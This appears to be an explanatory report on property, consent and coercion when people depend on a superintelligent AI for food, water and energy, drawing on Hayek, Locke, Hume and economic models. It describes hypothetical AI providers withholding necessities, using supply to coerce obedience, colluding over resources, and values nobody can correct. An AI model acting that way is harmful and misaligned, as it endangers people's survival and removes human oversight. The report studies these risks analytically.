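# Property, Consent and Recourse When People Depend on a Superintelligent AI for Resources

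## What does it mean to depend on an AI for resources?

People depend on an AI for resources when an AI system controls the supply of the food, water, energy, housing or income they live on, and they could not replace that supply if it stopped. Philosophers and lawyers have long written about people who live on what a landlord, an employer or a state provides, and many of the standard arguments about property and liberty concern those relations. The questions here are whether those arguments still hold when a superintelligent AI is in control, whether such a system would have reason to respect what people own, and what rights, consent or complaint could achieve against it.

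*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it similarly, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither definition mentions organisations. This omission matters for questions about resources because powerful suppliers today are usually restrained by regulators, courts, rival firms or, in extreme cases, armies, rather than by clever individuals. In this report, superintelligence therefore means an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at almost every task, including planning and persuasion.

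The worry dates back to at least 1970, when Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, said that once computers had control, people might never regain it and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow objects that even a well-kept pet is subject to a master, a condition political philosophers call domination.

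No superintelligent AI exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that many of the feared scenarios require capabilities nobody has demonstrated, or social conditions that may never arise. Forecasts differ by decades. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic gave a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defines this as AI that outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two forecasts concern different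 events, neither of which is quite superintelligence, so the gap between the dates is only a rough measure of the disagreement.

### Need, substitute and the power to stop

Essential resources are the things people cannot live or act without: water, food, energy, shelter, medicine, and the income to buy them. The provider is the party that controls their supply, whether a state, a firm or an AI.

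A person depends on a provider when she needs what it supplies, she has no workable substitute, and the provider has the power to stop the supply. All three conditions are necessary. Someone who buys bread from one of six bakeries on her street needs bread, and any of the bakers could refuse her, but she can go to another. A stamp collector may have only one dealer to buy from, but can live without stamps. A farmer in a dry valley needs rain and has no substitute for it, but nobody can withhold it from him, so he is vulnerable to the weather without depending on anyone in the sense used here.

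An alternative is workable only if it is available in time. A disused well that would take two years to restore does not help a family whose taps run dry this week. But handing a task to an AI does not by itself create dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about delegation in general, noting that people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. People become dependent when they can no longer reverse the arrangement at the time they need to.

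A supply can also fail without anyone stopping it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that most writers on "loss of control" mean losing control of the AI, while people ultimately care about control of things like a reliable food supply. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI gains control of anything. A breakdown at a pumping station cuts off the water just as a refusal to pump does, but a provider that can refuse can also set conditions for continuing the supply. Most of the difficult questions about rights and consent come from that ability.

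### Whose power is it?

Writers on AI and resources often run together three cases that need different answers.

In one form of dependence, the AI obeys a government or company, which directs the system that runs the farms and the power grid. However capable the AI is, humans then hold the power over the people who depend on it for food. A state with such an AI poses a familiar kind of danger by new means. Writing about national security, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that controls a highly capable AI threatens its rivals' survival, while a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone.

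Legally, any AI system that controls resources today is managing someone else's property. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) observes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own things. Corporations can own things, but humans ultimately make their decisions. The paper also warns that the distinction between managing someone else's property and holding one's own can quickly disappear in practice. A company might own every pump in a district even though nobody in the company can change how the pumps run anymore. Legal ownership is therefore a poor guide to which case applies. A better test is whether some person or public body could order the supply to stop or restart and see the order take effect.

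In the market case, by contrast, many AIs trade with one another and with people, and people own assets. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) models this economy as a set of agents $I = I_H \cup I_S$, where $I_H$ are the humans and $I_S$ the AIs. Each agent $i$ starts with an endowment $\omega_i$, its own stock of goods. The economy counts as superintelligent if at least one AI's capabilities substantially exceed the governing institutions' capacity to verify what it does and respond. Each agent also has a set of autonomy rights, and the theory runs into trouble when no transfer of wealth can substitute for one of those rights. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts in market dealings much as people and firms do.

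In a market, people can lose access to necessities without anyone deciding to cut them off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. The prices of these basics rise even while total output grows, until people can no longer afford necessities. As human customers come to control a smaller share of resources, producers may also switch from resource-intensive goods for people to more profitable work for AIs. No single seller has the power to cut a customer off, because she can go to another, but she loses access if her income no longer covers the price. Dependence in a market is therefore mostly dependence on what one's assets earn.

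People could also depend on a single AI that controls supply on its own account, with no government directing it and no competitors. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises the possibility that superintelligent entities with enough assets might collectively withhold resources from human use. A single provider could do this without anyone else's agreement.

The rest of this report covers the market case and the single provider. The obedient AI also raises serious problems, but they concern firms and governments, where laws, elections and lawsuits can at least act on people.

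### Owning a thing and controlling it

What would it mean for people in either of these cases to own something? Lawyers usually analyse ownership as a bundle of separate rights, which they call "sticks". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* reproduces the best-known list, the eleven "standard incidents" that the legal scholar A. M. Honoré set out in 1961. Four rights matter most here: to use the thing, to exclude others from it, to transfer it by sale or gift, and to take the income it yields. Different people can hold different rights in the same thing. For example, a landlord collects rent from a flat but may not enter it at will, while her tenant may live there but not sell it.

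Some theorists resist describing property as a bundle of rights. *Property and Ownership* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports their view that property is a substantial relation between a person and a thing, and that dividing it into pieces obscures its importance for a free society. They may be right about what property is, but the bundle is still the more useful description here, because an arrangement with an AI might easily leave people some rights and not others, such as the income from farmland but no say over the crops.

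In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out what the sticks consist of. He argued that the word "right" covers several distinct relations between one person and another. A woman who owns a well, for example, has a liberty to drink from it, meaning that she owes nobody a duty to leave the water alone. She has a claim that her neighbour keep out, and his duty to keep out is the same relation described from his side. She has a power to sell the well, which would change who owes what to whom. She also has an immunity, meaning that her neighbour has no power to change her legal position. If he writes a deed transferring the well to himself, it has no effect.

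Liberties and claims are about what people may and must do, while powers and immunities are about who can change those permissions and duties. For anyone who lives beside a much stronger party, the right that matters most is the immunity from expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent or fair payment. Honoré lists this immunity as the right to security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* gives the everyday version, which is that other people cannot unilaterally transfer title to a competent adult's property. Without this immunity, the owner of the well would keep her other rights only as long as her neighbour chose.

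All four are legal relations, however, and a Hohfeldian power is only an ability to alter rights and duties, which is different from the ability to shut a valve. Title, the legally recognised claim to own a thing, is therefore distinct from control, the practical power to use, withhold or redirect it, whoever holds title. (This definition of control is narrower than Chin and colleagues'.) A car thief, for example, has control of the car while his victim still has title to it.

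Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'Economics of Property Rights' Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, defends this distinction, which he calls property versus possession, against a school of economists who treat practical control as primary and legal right as secondary. His main argument is that people respect ownership partly out of self-interest, but also because they accept the law's authority and think it right to obey. This is persuasive as an account of human societies, but the evidence for it is about human beings and cannot show whether a superintelligence would have any similar disposition. If it had none, the economists' account would describe the position of people who depend on it better than Hodgson's would.

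Force also backs title to property among humans. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the owner of a steel factory can call the police to remove employees who occupy it against her wishes. More generally, Hodgson points out that an exchange of property involves at least three parties: the two who trade, and a state or other superior authority. A superintelligent provider would be more capable than the state, and the police would depend on it for food like everyone else, so it is hard to see who would be the superior authority.

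### An invented town

To keep these distinctions apart, imagine a town of 10,000 people whose essential resources all come from one AI. A "unit" is a made-up measure that combines food, water, energy, housing and medicine. Before the AI, the residents supplied themselves from their own wells, fields and generators (the "town's works"), which have now been unused for ten years.

| | Units per person per year | Units for the whole town |
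|---|---|---|
| What residents lived on before the AI | 20 | 200,000 |
| What they receive now | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| What the AI produces | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| What bare survival takes | 10 | 100,000 |
| What the town's works could yield now if supply stopped | 5 | 50,000 |

The residents live five times as well as they used to, on one percent of what the AI produces. Keeping them barely alive would take a tenth of one percent.

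If the supply had stopped in its first week, while the works still ran, each resident would have lost 80 units and gone back to living on 20, and nobody would have had to die. If it stopped after ten years, each person would have 5 units, half of what they need to survive. Equal shares would kill everyone, and the most ruthless rationing would save 5,000 people. This could happen without the AI changing anything during those years. At some point in the decade, the yield of the idle works fell below 10 units per person, and the residents may not have noticed because nobody was using the works.

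Green's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* describes two effects that are both present here. Deskilling occurs when an AI takes over a job and people lose the skill for it. Dependency occurs when an AI does a job that no human could do before, so the job does not get done without the AI. The town's works never produced 100 units a head, so 80 of those units are dependency in Green's narrow sense. The fall in what the works can produce, from 20 units to 5, is due to deskilling and a good deal of rust. If the AI stopped, losing the 80 units would be a hardship, but people would die because the town could no longer produce the other 15.

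Suppose the residents hold perfect title to the reservoir, the pumps and the fields, with the immunity intact, but the AI controls all three. If the pumps stop, the residents will have no water, even though the land register is unchanged and no one has expropriated anything. Now suppose the residents own nothing at all, but they have kept the old works in repair and can run them without the AI. If the pumps stopped, they would lose most of their comfort but survive.

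## Does the case for spreading ownership among many people still hold?

Liberal economists have given two main reasons for spreading ownership of farms, factories and wells among many people. The first is that a single owner of everything could make people do what it wanted. The second is that a single owner would run things badly, because no single mind can know enough. They developed both arguments between about 1920 and the 1960s, when the single owner they feared was a socialist state. A superintelligent provider considerably weakens the argument about knowledge and makes the argument about power more urgent.

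### Control of the means to all ends

The best-known version of the argument about power comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Defenders of central planning had assured people that a planned economy would restrict them only in economic matters and leave the higher things in life alone. Hayek answered that nobody except a miser has purely economic ends. People want money for what they can do with it, whether that is feeding a child or printing a pamphlet. His argument has four steps:

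1. People need material means for nearly all their ends.
2. In a modern economy, other people supply nearly all of those means.
3. Whoever has sole control of the means decides which ends to serve.
4. So a party that controls the whole economy decides which of everyone's ends to serve, and its power extends to every part of life.

In a competitive market, a buyer refused by one seller can turn to another. Prices also keep people from getting what they want, but nobody sets them for that purpose. A woman who can't afford paper for her pamphlet has been outbid by other buyers, who may have no opinion of her politics. *The Road to Serfdom* therefore argues that individuals are free because control is divided among many independent people, and warns that anyone who held all of it would have complete power, even if they acted in the name of society.

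This argument doesn't depend on the controller being greedy. Hayek expected a planning authority to be less interested in profit than a private monopolist, but thought it would still have complete power because it would decide what people got and on what terms. Letting people spend their income freely would hardly help, since the power comes from control over production. If the town's AI gave each resident vouchers worth 100 units, it would still determine what the vouchers could buy.

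The argument relies on scarcity. A controller has to choose among people's ends only because those ends compete for the same means. Hayek accepted that real plenty would remove the problem, but wrote that anyone who talked about "potential plenty" was either dishonest or ignorant. That was reasonable in 1944. In the town, the AI could raise every resident's supply tenfold and still keep 90 percent of its output, so most of the hard choices could disappear. But that would be up to the AI, which could still stop the supply, however plentiful it was.

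Milton Friedman, the American economist, added in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that separate owners can pay for opposition to the government. Campaigning costs money, and where the state owns everything, a dissident must ask the state to fund the campaign against it. Under private ownership, he needs only a few rich backers, or a publisher who expects his book to sell. Friedman's examples included Hollywood writers whom the studios had blacklisted as suspected communists but who kept selling scripts under other names because producers wanted good ones. He contrasted them with Winston Churchill, who couldn't get airtime on British radio in the 1930s, when it was a government monopoly.

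This check works only if the owners' wealth is out of the ruler's reach. Suppose a rich resident of the town offers to finance a campaign to change the AI's terms. She must buy the paper and heat the hall with resources the AI supplies. She owns half the fields in the district, but the AI runs them, so owning them gives her no independent means of opposing it.

Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that the essential thing in modern society is that no one other agent has exclusive control of the means a person needs, not that she owns property. Someone who owns almost nothing can be free if many suppliers will deal with her. By the same reasoning, dividing title to the town's reservoir into 10,000 equal shares would give the residents little protection if one AI still ran the pumps.

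### The only spring in the oasis

Hayek defined coercion as threatening someone with harm to make her serve the coercer's purposes instead of her own. The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the options so that obedience is the least painful. Not every hard bargain is coercion by this definition. A famous painter who asks an enormous fee for a portrait coerces nobody. Neither does the only employer willing to hire a starving man, even at a very low wage, unless the employer uses the man's predicament to control his conduct.

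Hayek's exception is the owner of a spring in an oasis. Settlers arrive expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, but a second spring dries up and they must do whatever the owner demands or die. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion, because the owner can withhold something indispensable. The town's history is similar, with the decayed works in place of the second spring. Robert Nozick's similar example of a water hole raises a different issue, whether anyone could justly own the only source, which the next section discusses.

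Some of Hayek's sharpest critics were fellow libertarians. Hayek had counted a service as crucial if a person needed it to preserve what she most valued. In *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, Ronald Hamowy imagined a host who invites a guest to a party on condition that she wash all the silver and china. By Hayek's definition, the host would be coercing her if she valued social prestige enough. Hamowy is right that this goes too far, but a definition limited to essential resources avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what people happen to value. An essay from the Mises Institute also rejects the oasis case, on the ground that an owner's refusal to exchange is not coercion. This is a dispute about the word, since the settlers have the same reason to obey the owner whether or not we call it coercion.

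Hayek's preferred remedy was to make the monopolist treat all customers alike. This can protect a dissident from a human owner, who would lose business if he raised everyone's price to punish one person. But the town's AI has no business to lose, and it could cut every resident to the same 5 units without discriminating against anyone. The remedy also needs someone strong enough to enforce it.

Hayek compared the oasis with a larger case, a state that employs everyone. He quoted Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik leader, who wrote in 1937 that in such a country opposition meant slow starvation. The old rule that those who did not work would not eat had been replaced by "who does not obey shall not eat." But the state Trotsky described still needed workers, so although it could starve some of its opponents, it would have damaged itself by starving a large part of the workforce. A provider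 with no use for labour could carry out the threat and lose almost nothing. It would also have less reason to make the threat, since 10,000 residents could do little for it except stay out of its way.

### An AI that charges nothing

Suppose the AI asks the residents for nothing, not even good behaviour. By Hayek's definition it isn't coercing them, because it makes no threat and demands no conduct. He also wrote that coercion presupposes a human agent, while circumstances can only compel. The requirement of a human agent shouldn't exempt an AI. Hayek drew this distinction because nature, however unpredictable, doesn't set out to frustrate anyone's plans, while a person with sole control of the relevant facts can steer what others do. An AI can do the same if it can make the residents' future water supply depend on their behaviour.

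Such an AI would still have the power to coerce, and Hayek objected to the power as well as its use. He described a state that was the only employer as possessing unlimited powers of coercion, without supposing that it would use all of them. A free supply leaves that power intact. (Whether people are unfree under a power that is never used has its own literature, which a later section covers.)

A generous supplier can also threaten people's independence in a way that a profit-seeking one does not. Hayek argued that people are independent of their suppliers largely because suppliers act for their own advantage and care little what customers do with the goods. A baker who needs the money sells to the priest and the atheist alike. Hayek warned that if suppliers sold only to people whose ends they approved of, everyone would be very dependent on their suppliers' beliefs. An AI that gains nothing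 from people will supply them only if it has some other motive, such as caring about their welfare. If it does care about their welfare, it may well have views on how they should live.

Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that a rich society could guarantee everybody enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy without endangering general freedom. But he meant a guarantee alongside a market, where people who received it could still find other suppliers and employers. Even then, he thought there was an important question about whether people who relied on the community should indefinitely keep all the same liberties as the rest, and he left it open. In the town, that question would apply to everyone, because everyone relies on the provider.

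Hayek's definition of coercion is least useful when the provider is merely indifferent. Hayek held that if someone harms a person without meaning to make her serve his ends, the effect on her freedom is no different from that of a fire or a flood. Under this definition, an AI that diverts the town's water to cool its computers, with no thought for the residents, coerces nobody, even if at least half of them die. Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns this sort of case. Hayek's remedy of several independent suppliers would still help here.

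### Could a planner do without prices?

The argument about power gives ordinary people a reason to want ownership spread widely, but it gives a ruler no reason to allow it. The argument about knowledge gave rulers one, because it implied that a state that owned everything would be poor.

Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's older colleague, made the first version of this argument in 1920. Suppose a planner has to lay a water main and could use copper, steel or plastic, all of which would carry water. The least wasteful choice depends on what else people could have made with the copper, what the steelworks would otherwise have produced, and so on through the whole economy. Market prices sum this up in a number. But if the state owns all the copper and steel, nobody trades them, so they have no market price and the planner can't tell which material would waste least.

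The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes this procedure as already an algorithm, in which the board announces prices, watches for shortages and surpluses, and revises the prices. Lange went further in a late essay, *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He thought that a computer could now solve the planner's equations directly, and that the market was a kind of calculating device from before the electronic age.

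The simplest such equations come from the economist Wassily Leontief. Let $d$ be the list of goods that people want to consume, and let $A$ be a table of how much of each good it takes to make one of each other good. Total output $x$ must cover both:

$$x = Ax + d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = (I - A)^{-1}d.$$

Suppose the residents want 100 tanks of water and 50 batteries of power a day. Pumping a tank uses a fifth of a battery, and generating a battery of power uses a tenth of a tank for cooling. Total water is then 100 plus a tenth of total power, and total power is 50 plus a fifth of total water. The solution is about 107 tanks and 71 batteries. Real economies have millions of goods, but *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) reports that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be the obstacle. The remaining objection, according to the paper, is that the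 planner would not know what to compute.

Hayek made this point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The equations start from figures such as the 100 tanks and the fifth of a battery, and Hayek argued that no single mind ever has those figures for a whole society. The knowledge exists only in scattered pieces. One person knows that a pump bearing is wearing out, and another knows that a lorry is going back half empty. People can't put some of what they know into words, and some of it is out of date by the time a report reaches the capital. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

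### What advanced AI changes

Mises and Hayek wrote about human planners. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which sets out the Austrian school's theory as axioms and proofs, states this limit and adds that a deity would be outside the theory's scope. A superintelligence is neither a deity nor the kind of planner Mises and Hayek had in mind. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have fundamentally changed the question even if Hayek was right about decentralisation.

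*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the most precise account of how it might do so. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, like a café chain and the people who run its branches. All three decide how much effort to invest. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join.

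Who should own the ovens depends mainly on two numbers. The first, $\lambda$, is at least 1 and measures how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters coordinates all the assets. The second, $\alpha$, lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of her effort's yield that she could obtain without headquarters. Let $v$ be what a little extra effort yields when she works with headquarters and her own branch alone. Leaving out a term that is equal in both cases, central ownership rewards her with $\lambda v/6$ for that effort, and local ownership with $v/6 + \alpha v/2$. Headquarters has at least as much incentive to invest under central ownership, so central ownership yields more in total whenever

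$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

If a manager could get a fifth of the yield alone, coordination would have to raise yields by more than 60 percent to meet this condition.

Hayek's case appears in the model when the ovens are useless without local knowledge that only the manager can hold. Headquarters then can't realise the gains from coordination, and local ownership is always better. AI changes this by turning what managers know into records that headquarters can copy, such as sales data and transcripts. It also increases the number of branches that headquarters can attend to. With $N$ managers, of whom headquarters can handle only $K$, the condition becomes

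$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

If the town's 10,000 residents are the managers, each with her own plot, and $\alpha$ stays at a fifth, a planner that could handle 100 plots would need coordination to multiply yields by about 120. A planner that could handle all 10,000 would need coordination to multiply them by only 1.2.

The term $\alpha v/2$ represents what a manager could get if her negotiations with headquarters broke down. In the model, this fallback gives her an incentive to work, and central ownership is more efficient when the gains from coordination outweigh that incentive. For a resident whose water might stop, the same fallback could decide whether she lives. An arrangement can therefore be efficient in this model by removing the fallback that Hayek's argument about power was meant to protect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge the related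 danger that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

They also give examples of central control from real firms. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart later did something similar with stock across the United States. The examples show that headquarters can use local knowledge once it has the data. But both companies bought their supplies in markets and could look up the price of butter, so these cases are weak evidence that a planner could manage without any markets.

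*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's reply to the paper, argues that AI might equally spread decisions out. Much of what makes a café chain work is knowledge held at headquarters, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. If AI makes this knowledge available to everyone, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about Hayek and command economies. His case for decentralization assumes that AI remains under human control and that several competing models stay available. Both assumptions are reasonable for today's tools, but neither is true of the town.

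To compare planning with markets directly, Fernández Salguero simulated economies with 150 industries and 140 firms, running each under a computational planner and two kinds of market. Over ten economies, the average welfare loss score was 0.10 under the planner, 0.31 under the ordinary market and 0.27 under a market with stronger trading. In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 percent under the ordinary market. But he warns against reading these results as a victory for planning. The planner had a table of who needs what from whom, which gave it much of the knowledge that Hayek said a planner could not have. The market's firms didn't use this table, and in a representative run, 41 percent of industries had no firm at all. The program also guaranteed the planner's good conduct by fixing its violations of people's rights at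 zero.

On balance, the argument about knowledge is much weaker against a superintelligent provider than it was against a ministry, but it still has some force because signals take time to travel and some events surprise everyone. If many AIs traded with one another, they too would probably use prices, since none would know everything the others knew. An economy in which only AIs owned property could therefore make full use of scattered knowledge, so the argument supports having many owners but doesn't require any of them to be human.

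### If the planner can predict what people want

The remaining knowledge people might hold is of their own wants. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that predictive models do less well when preferences are highly idiosyncratic, and that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly. If each of the town's 10,000 residents makes ten choices a day and the AI predicts 99 percent correctly, it still gets 1,000 wrong every day, and most of those errors probably affect people with unusual tastes. Today, a shopper with an unusual taste can look for a shop that caters to it.

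Even perfect predictions of what each resident wants would not settle what to do when those wants conflict. If one household wants a quiet valley and another wants a racetrack, somebody still has to decide whose wish matters more. People also form some wants only when they face a choice and see what they would have to give up, so there may be nothing definite to predict beforehand.

A further problem is that an AI provider skilled at persuasion can make its forecasts accurate by changing what people want, not only by learning what they want. If it predicts that residents will prefer small flats, and over ten years persuades them to, its forecasting record will look excellent. Residents could detect this only if they had a source of ideas and comparisons that the AI did not control.

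Hayek's objection in *The Road to Serfdom* would stand even without any of this. He said it mattered whether people or the planner decided which needs were more important, as well as whether people could satisfy their needs. A provider that knows what a woman would choose and gives it to her has still made the choice for her. Many people would happily let it choose their groceries based on a good forecast, but they might want to decide for themselves whom to live near or what to campaign for. Once the provider makes all the decisions, they can no longer change which ones they delegate.

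### What rulers have needed from the ruled

Dispersed property alone has never protected people from the state, which could usually seize it. States have been restrained by their need for enough people to think that obeying is right or in their interest. David Hume gave the classic account in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He found it surprising that the few could govern the many so easily when the many are stronger, and concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a tyrant who rules his subjects by force must persuade his own guards to follow him.

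Hume distinguished a ruler's guards from his subjects, and the guards matter more here. A dictator can ignore what peasants think for years, but not what the people who carry the weapons think. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A superintelligent provider whose machines do the guarding has no human guards who could refuse its orders.

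*Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to economies as well as governments. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but it may matter more that institutions can't run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of national output, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay workers. Governments have educated people and extended rights to them partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. The paper argues that these reasons disappear if AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and replaces soldiers, even if elections continue and no AI seizes power.

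Other writers make a closely related argument about incentives, which they call "the intelligence curse" by analogy with the curse of oil wealth. Oil wealth can free a government from needing its citizens' taxes (a later section examines the evidence on oil states). A feudal lord wanted to extract as much as possible from his peasants, which at least required keeping them alive. An industrial state did better by educating its people. A state with AI labour has little economic reason to keep its people alive or educate them. The argument also implies that money will still matter after advanced AI, contrary to a common idea. If machines can replace nearly any worker, owners of capital can buy results without having to find and persuade talented people, and those who have only their labour to offer lose most of their bargaining power.

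The table compares the checks on the three kinds of provider. Its last column describes the town's AI.

| Check | State | Firm | Single superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers | Strong, though weaker where oil pays the bills | Needs workers | None, once machines do the work |
| Refusal from within | Officials and soldiers can disobey | Staff can strike, leak or resign | No human staff to refuse |
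| Rivals | Other states, opposition parties | Other firms | None |
| Customers | Few direct customers, but voters in a democracy | Buyers who can go elsewhere | Needs no one's custom |
| Mortality | Rulers die and governments fall | Managers retire and firms go bankrupt | No natural lifespan |

One easily overlooked limit on a person's power is that the person eventually dies. Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, after nearly four decades of dictatorship. An AI could break down or be replaced, but people would have no particular reason to expect to outlive it.

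*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This affects how likely the whole process is, because people would keep some of their leverage if progress stalled while they were still needed for many jobs. The objection matters less for the town, where the AI can already do everything. Losing a check on a ruler also does not necessarily lead to harm. A ruler who no longer needs people has one fewer reason to treat them well, but some rulers have had other reasons.

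### Rival AIs and built-in values

Two proposals might restore the protection that automation removes. The first is that several powerful AIs could restrain one another, as states and firms do. This would be Friedman's argument with AIs as the separate owners. If a second AI offered the town's residents 100 units each, the first could no longer starve them into obedience, even if neither AI cared about them.

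That works only if the second AI wants to take the residents in. Firms compete for customers because customers bring money. Two AIs that gain nothing from the residents might compete over land and energy and leave the people near both of them as badly off as the losing AI, or they might agree to divide the valley between them. (A later section covers formal models of how such AIs might bargain or fight.) Rivalry protects people best when those people still own something worth having, or when at least one rival values them for its own reasons. Widespread human ownership could therefore still help in a market of AIs, because residents with their own income would be customers worth competing for, as long as the AIs respected their property rights.

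The other reply is that developers could build the restraint in. An AI might value people's welfare, or refuse to use food and water as a threat, whatever it stood to gain. Unlike Hume's check, this would not require people to be useful or strong. A provider made up of many AI systems might even have something like Hume's guards, if the systems working the valves would refuse an order to close them. But a ruler can't be sure which soldiers will disobey, because their upbringings differ. Copies of one AI are likely to share the same values, so if one would close the valve, probably all of them would.

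People can also withdraw their support from a ruler who turns out badly. They would have no comparable way to change the values that developers had built into an AI, unless the developers had left someone able to do so. The residents could be safer than most people have been under human governments if those values were good and stable, but nobody in the town could correct them if they were slightly wrong.

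## Could an AI come to own essential resources justly?

Even an AI trained to respect property would need to know who owns what. Suppose the town's AI has found a new aquifer under the valley, built a desalination plant on the coast, and run the old reservoir for ten years, while the residents forgot how to run it themselves. Which of these, if any, could it rightfully own? Most philosophical theories of ownership start from similar cases, in which someone gathers, digs up or makes something that nobody owned before.

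### Mixing labour

The most influential theory comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* of 1689. Locke assumed that God had given the earth to everyone in common, and asked how one person could then come to own an apple. His argument has four steps:

1. Every person owns herself.
2. So she owns her labour.
3. When she picks an apple from a wild tree, she joins her labour to it.
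4. Nobody else has a right to her labour, so nobody else has a right to the apple.

She doesn't need anyone's permission. Locke remarked that if people had needed everyone's consent before they could eat, they would have starved even with plenty of food around them.

Locke held that a person taking resources must leave "enough, and as good" for others and may take only what she can use before it spoils. He thought early people could hardly have broken these conditions, because no one's labour could take everything and no one could consume more than a small part of it. Someone who drank from a river, for example, left plenty of water for the next person.

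Locke argued that one person's labor could claim only a small share of the land, but a superintelligence could work every field in the valley at once. His rule against letting goods spoil would hardly restrain it either. A farmer's surplus rots if she can't eat or sell it, but an AI can turn its surplus into power for its computers. The town's AI might find a use for everything it doesn't give the residents. The only remaining limit is Locke's condition that enough and as good be left for others, which the AI would break by taking the last good spring.

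Locke also argued that enclosing land helps other people, because ten farmed acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, so a man who lives off ten enclosed acres in effect gives ninety to mankind. The AI could make a similar argument, since it produces 500 times what the residents used to live on. But Locke's farmer leaves the ninety acres for others to use, whereas if the AI encloses all hundred, people get only what it chooses to give them.

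Locke's argument that people acquire property by mixing their labour with resources assumes that the labourer owns herself, so whether it applies to an AI depends on whether the AI owns itself. Locke held that a man owns the turf his servant cuts and the grass his horse eats. By the same reasoning, a company that owns an AI also owns the desalination plant the AI built. The difficult case is an AI with no plausible owner, perhaps because the company has dissolved.

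Being made by people doesn't necessarily prevent an AI from owning things, because Locke thought people were made too. Earlier in the same work, he wrote that human beings are God's workmanship and therefore God's property, yet none of them may treat another as made for his use. So in his view, a made thing can own itself against everyone except its maker. An AI's maker is a company, so by this reasoning the company seems to own the AI and everything it acquires.

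But Locke denied, in his *First Treatise*, that parents own their children by having made them. Parents don't design a child's body, he argued, and couldn't explain how its parts work. Similarly, AI developers write the training procedure but don't choose the billions of numbers it produces, and they can explain only some of what those numbers do. By Locke's test their claim as makers is rather weak, although they could still claim the AI because they paid for it. Even if developers don't own the AI, that doesn't show that it owns itself. Children own themselves because they are persons, and the labour argument has to assume that an AI could be a person in that sense.

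Even if a labourer owns herself, we still need to know how much her labour entitles her to own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a private astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch or the whole planet. An AI that drills into the aquifer might plausibly own the well and the water it has pumped, but it's hard to see why it would own the water still underground. Its labour gives it no claim to the reservoir, which the residents already owned, just as servicing a car for ten years doesn't make a mechanic its owner.

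### A right to another's surplus

In the *First Treatise*, Locke answered Robert Filmer, a defender of absolute monarchy. Filmer had argued that God gave Adam the whole world as private property and that kings inherited Adam's authority. Locke replied that even the owner of the whole world would have no authority over anyone else.

The obvious objection was that such an owner could starve anyone who disobeyed. Locke answered that God had never given anybody property of that kind. A person in extreme want, with no other means of living, has a right to enough of another's plenty to keep him alive. Nor may the owner use that need to make the poor man his vassal. Locke compared this to holding a dagger to a man's throat and offering him death or slavery. (A later section deals with which offers count as threats.)

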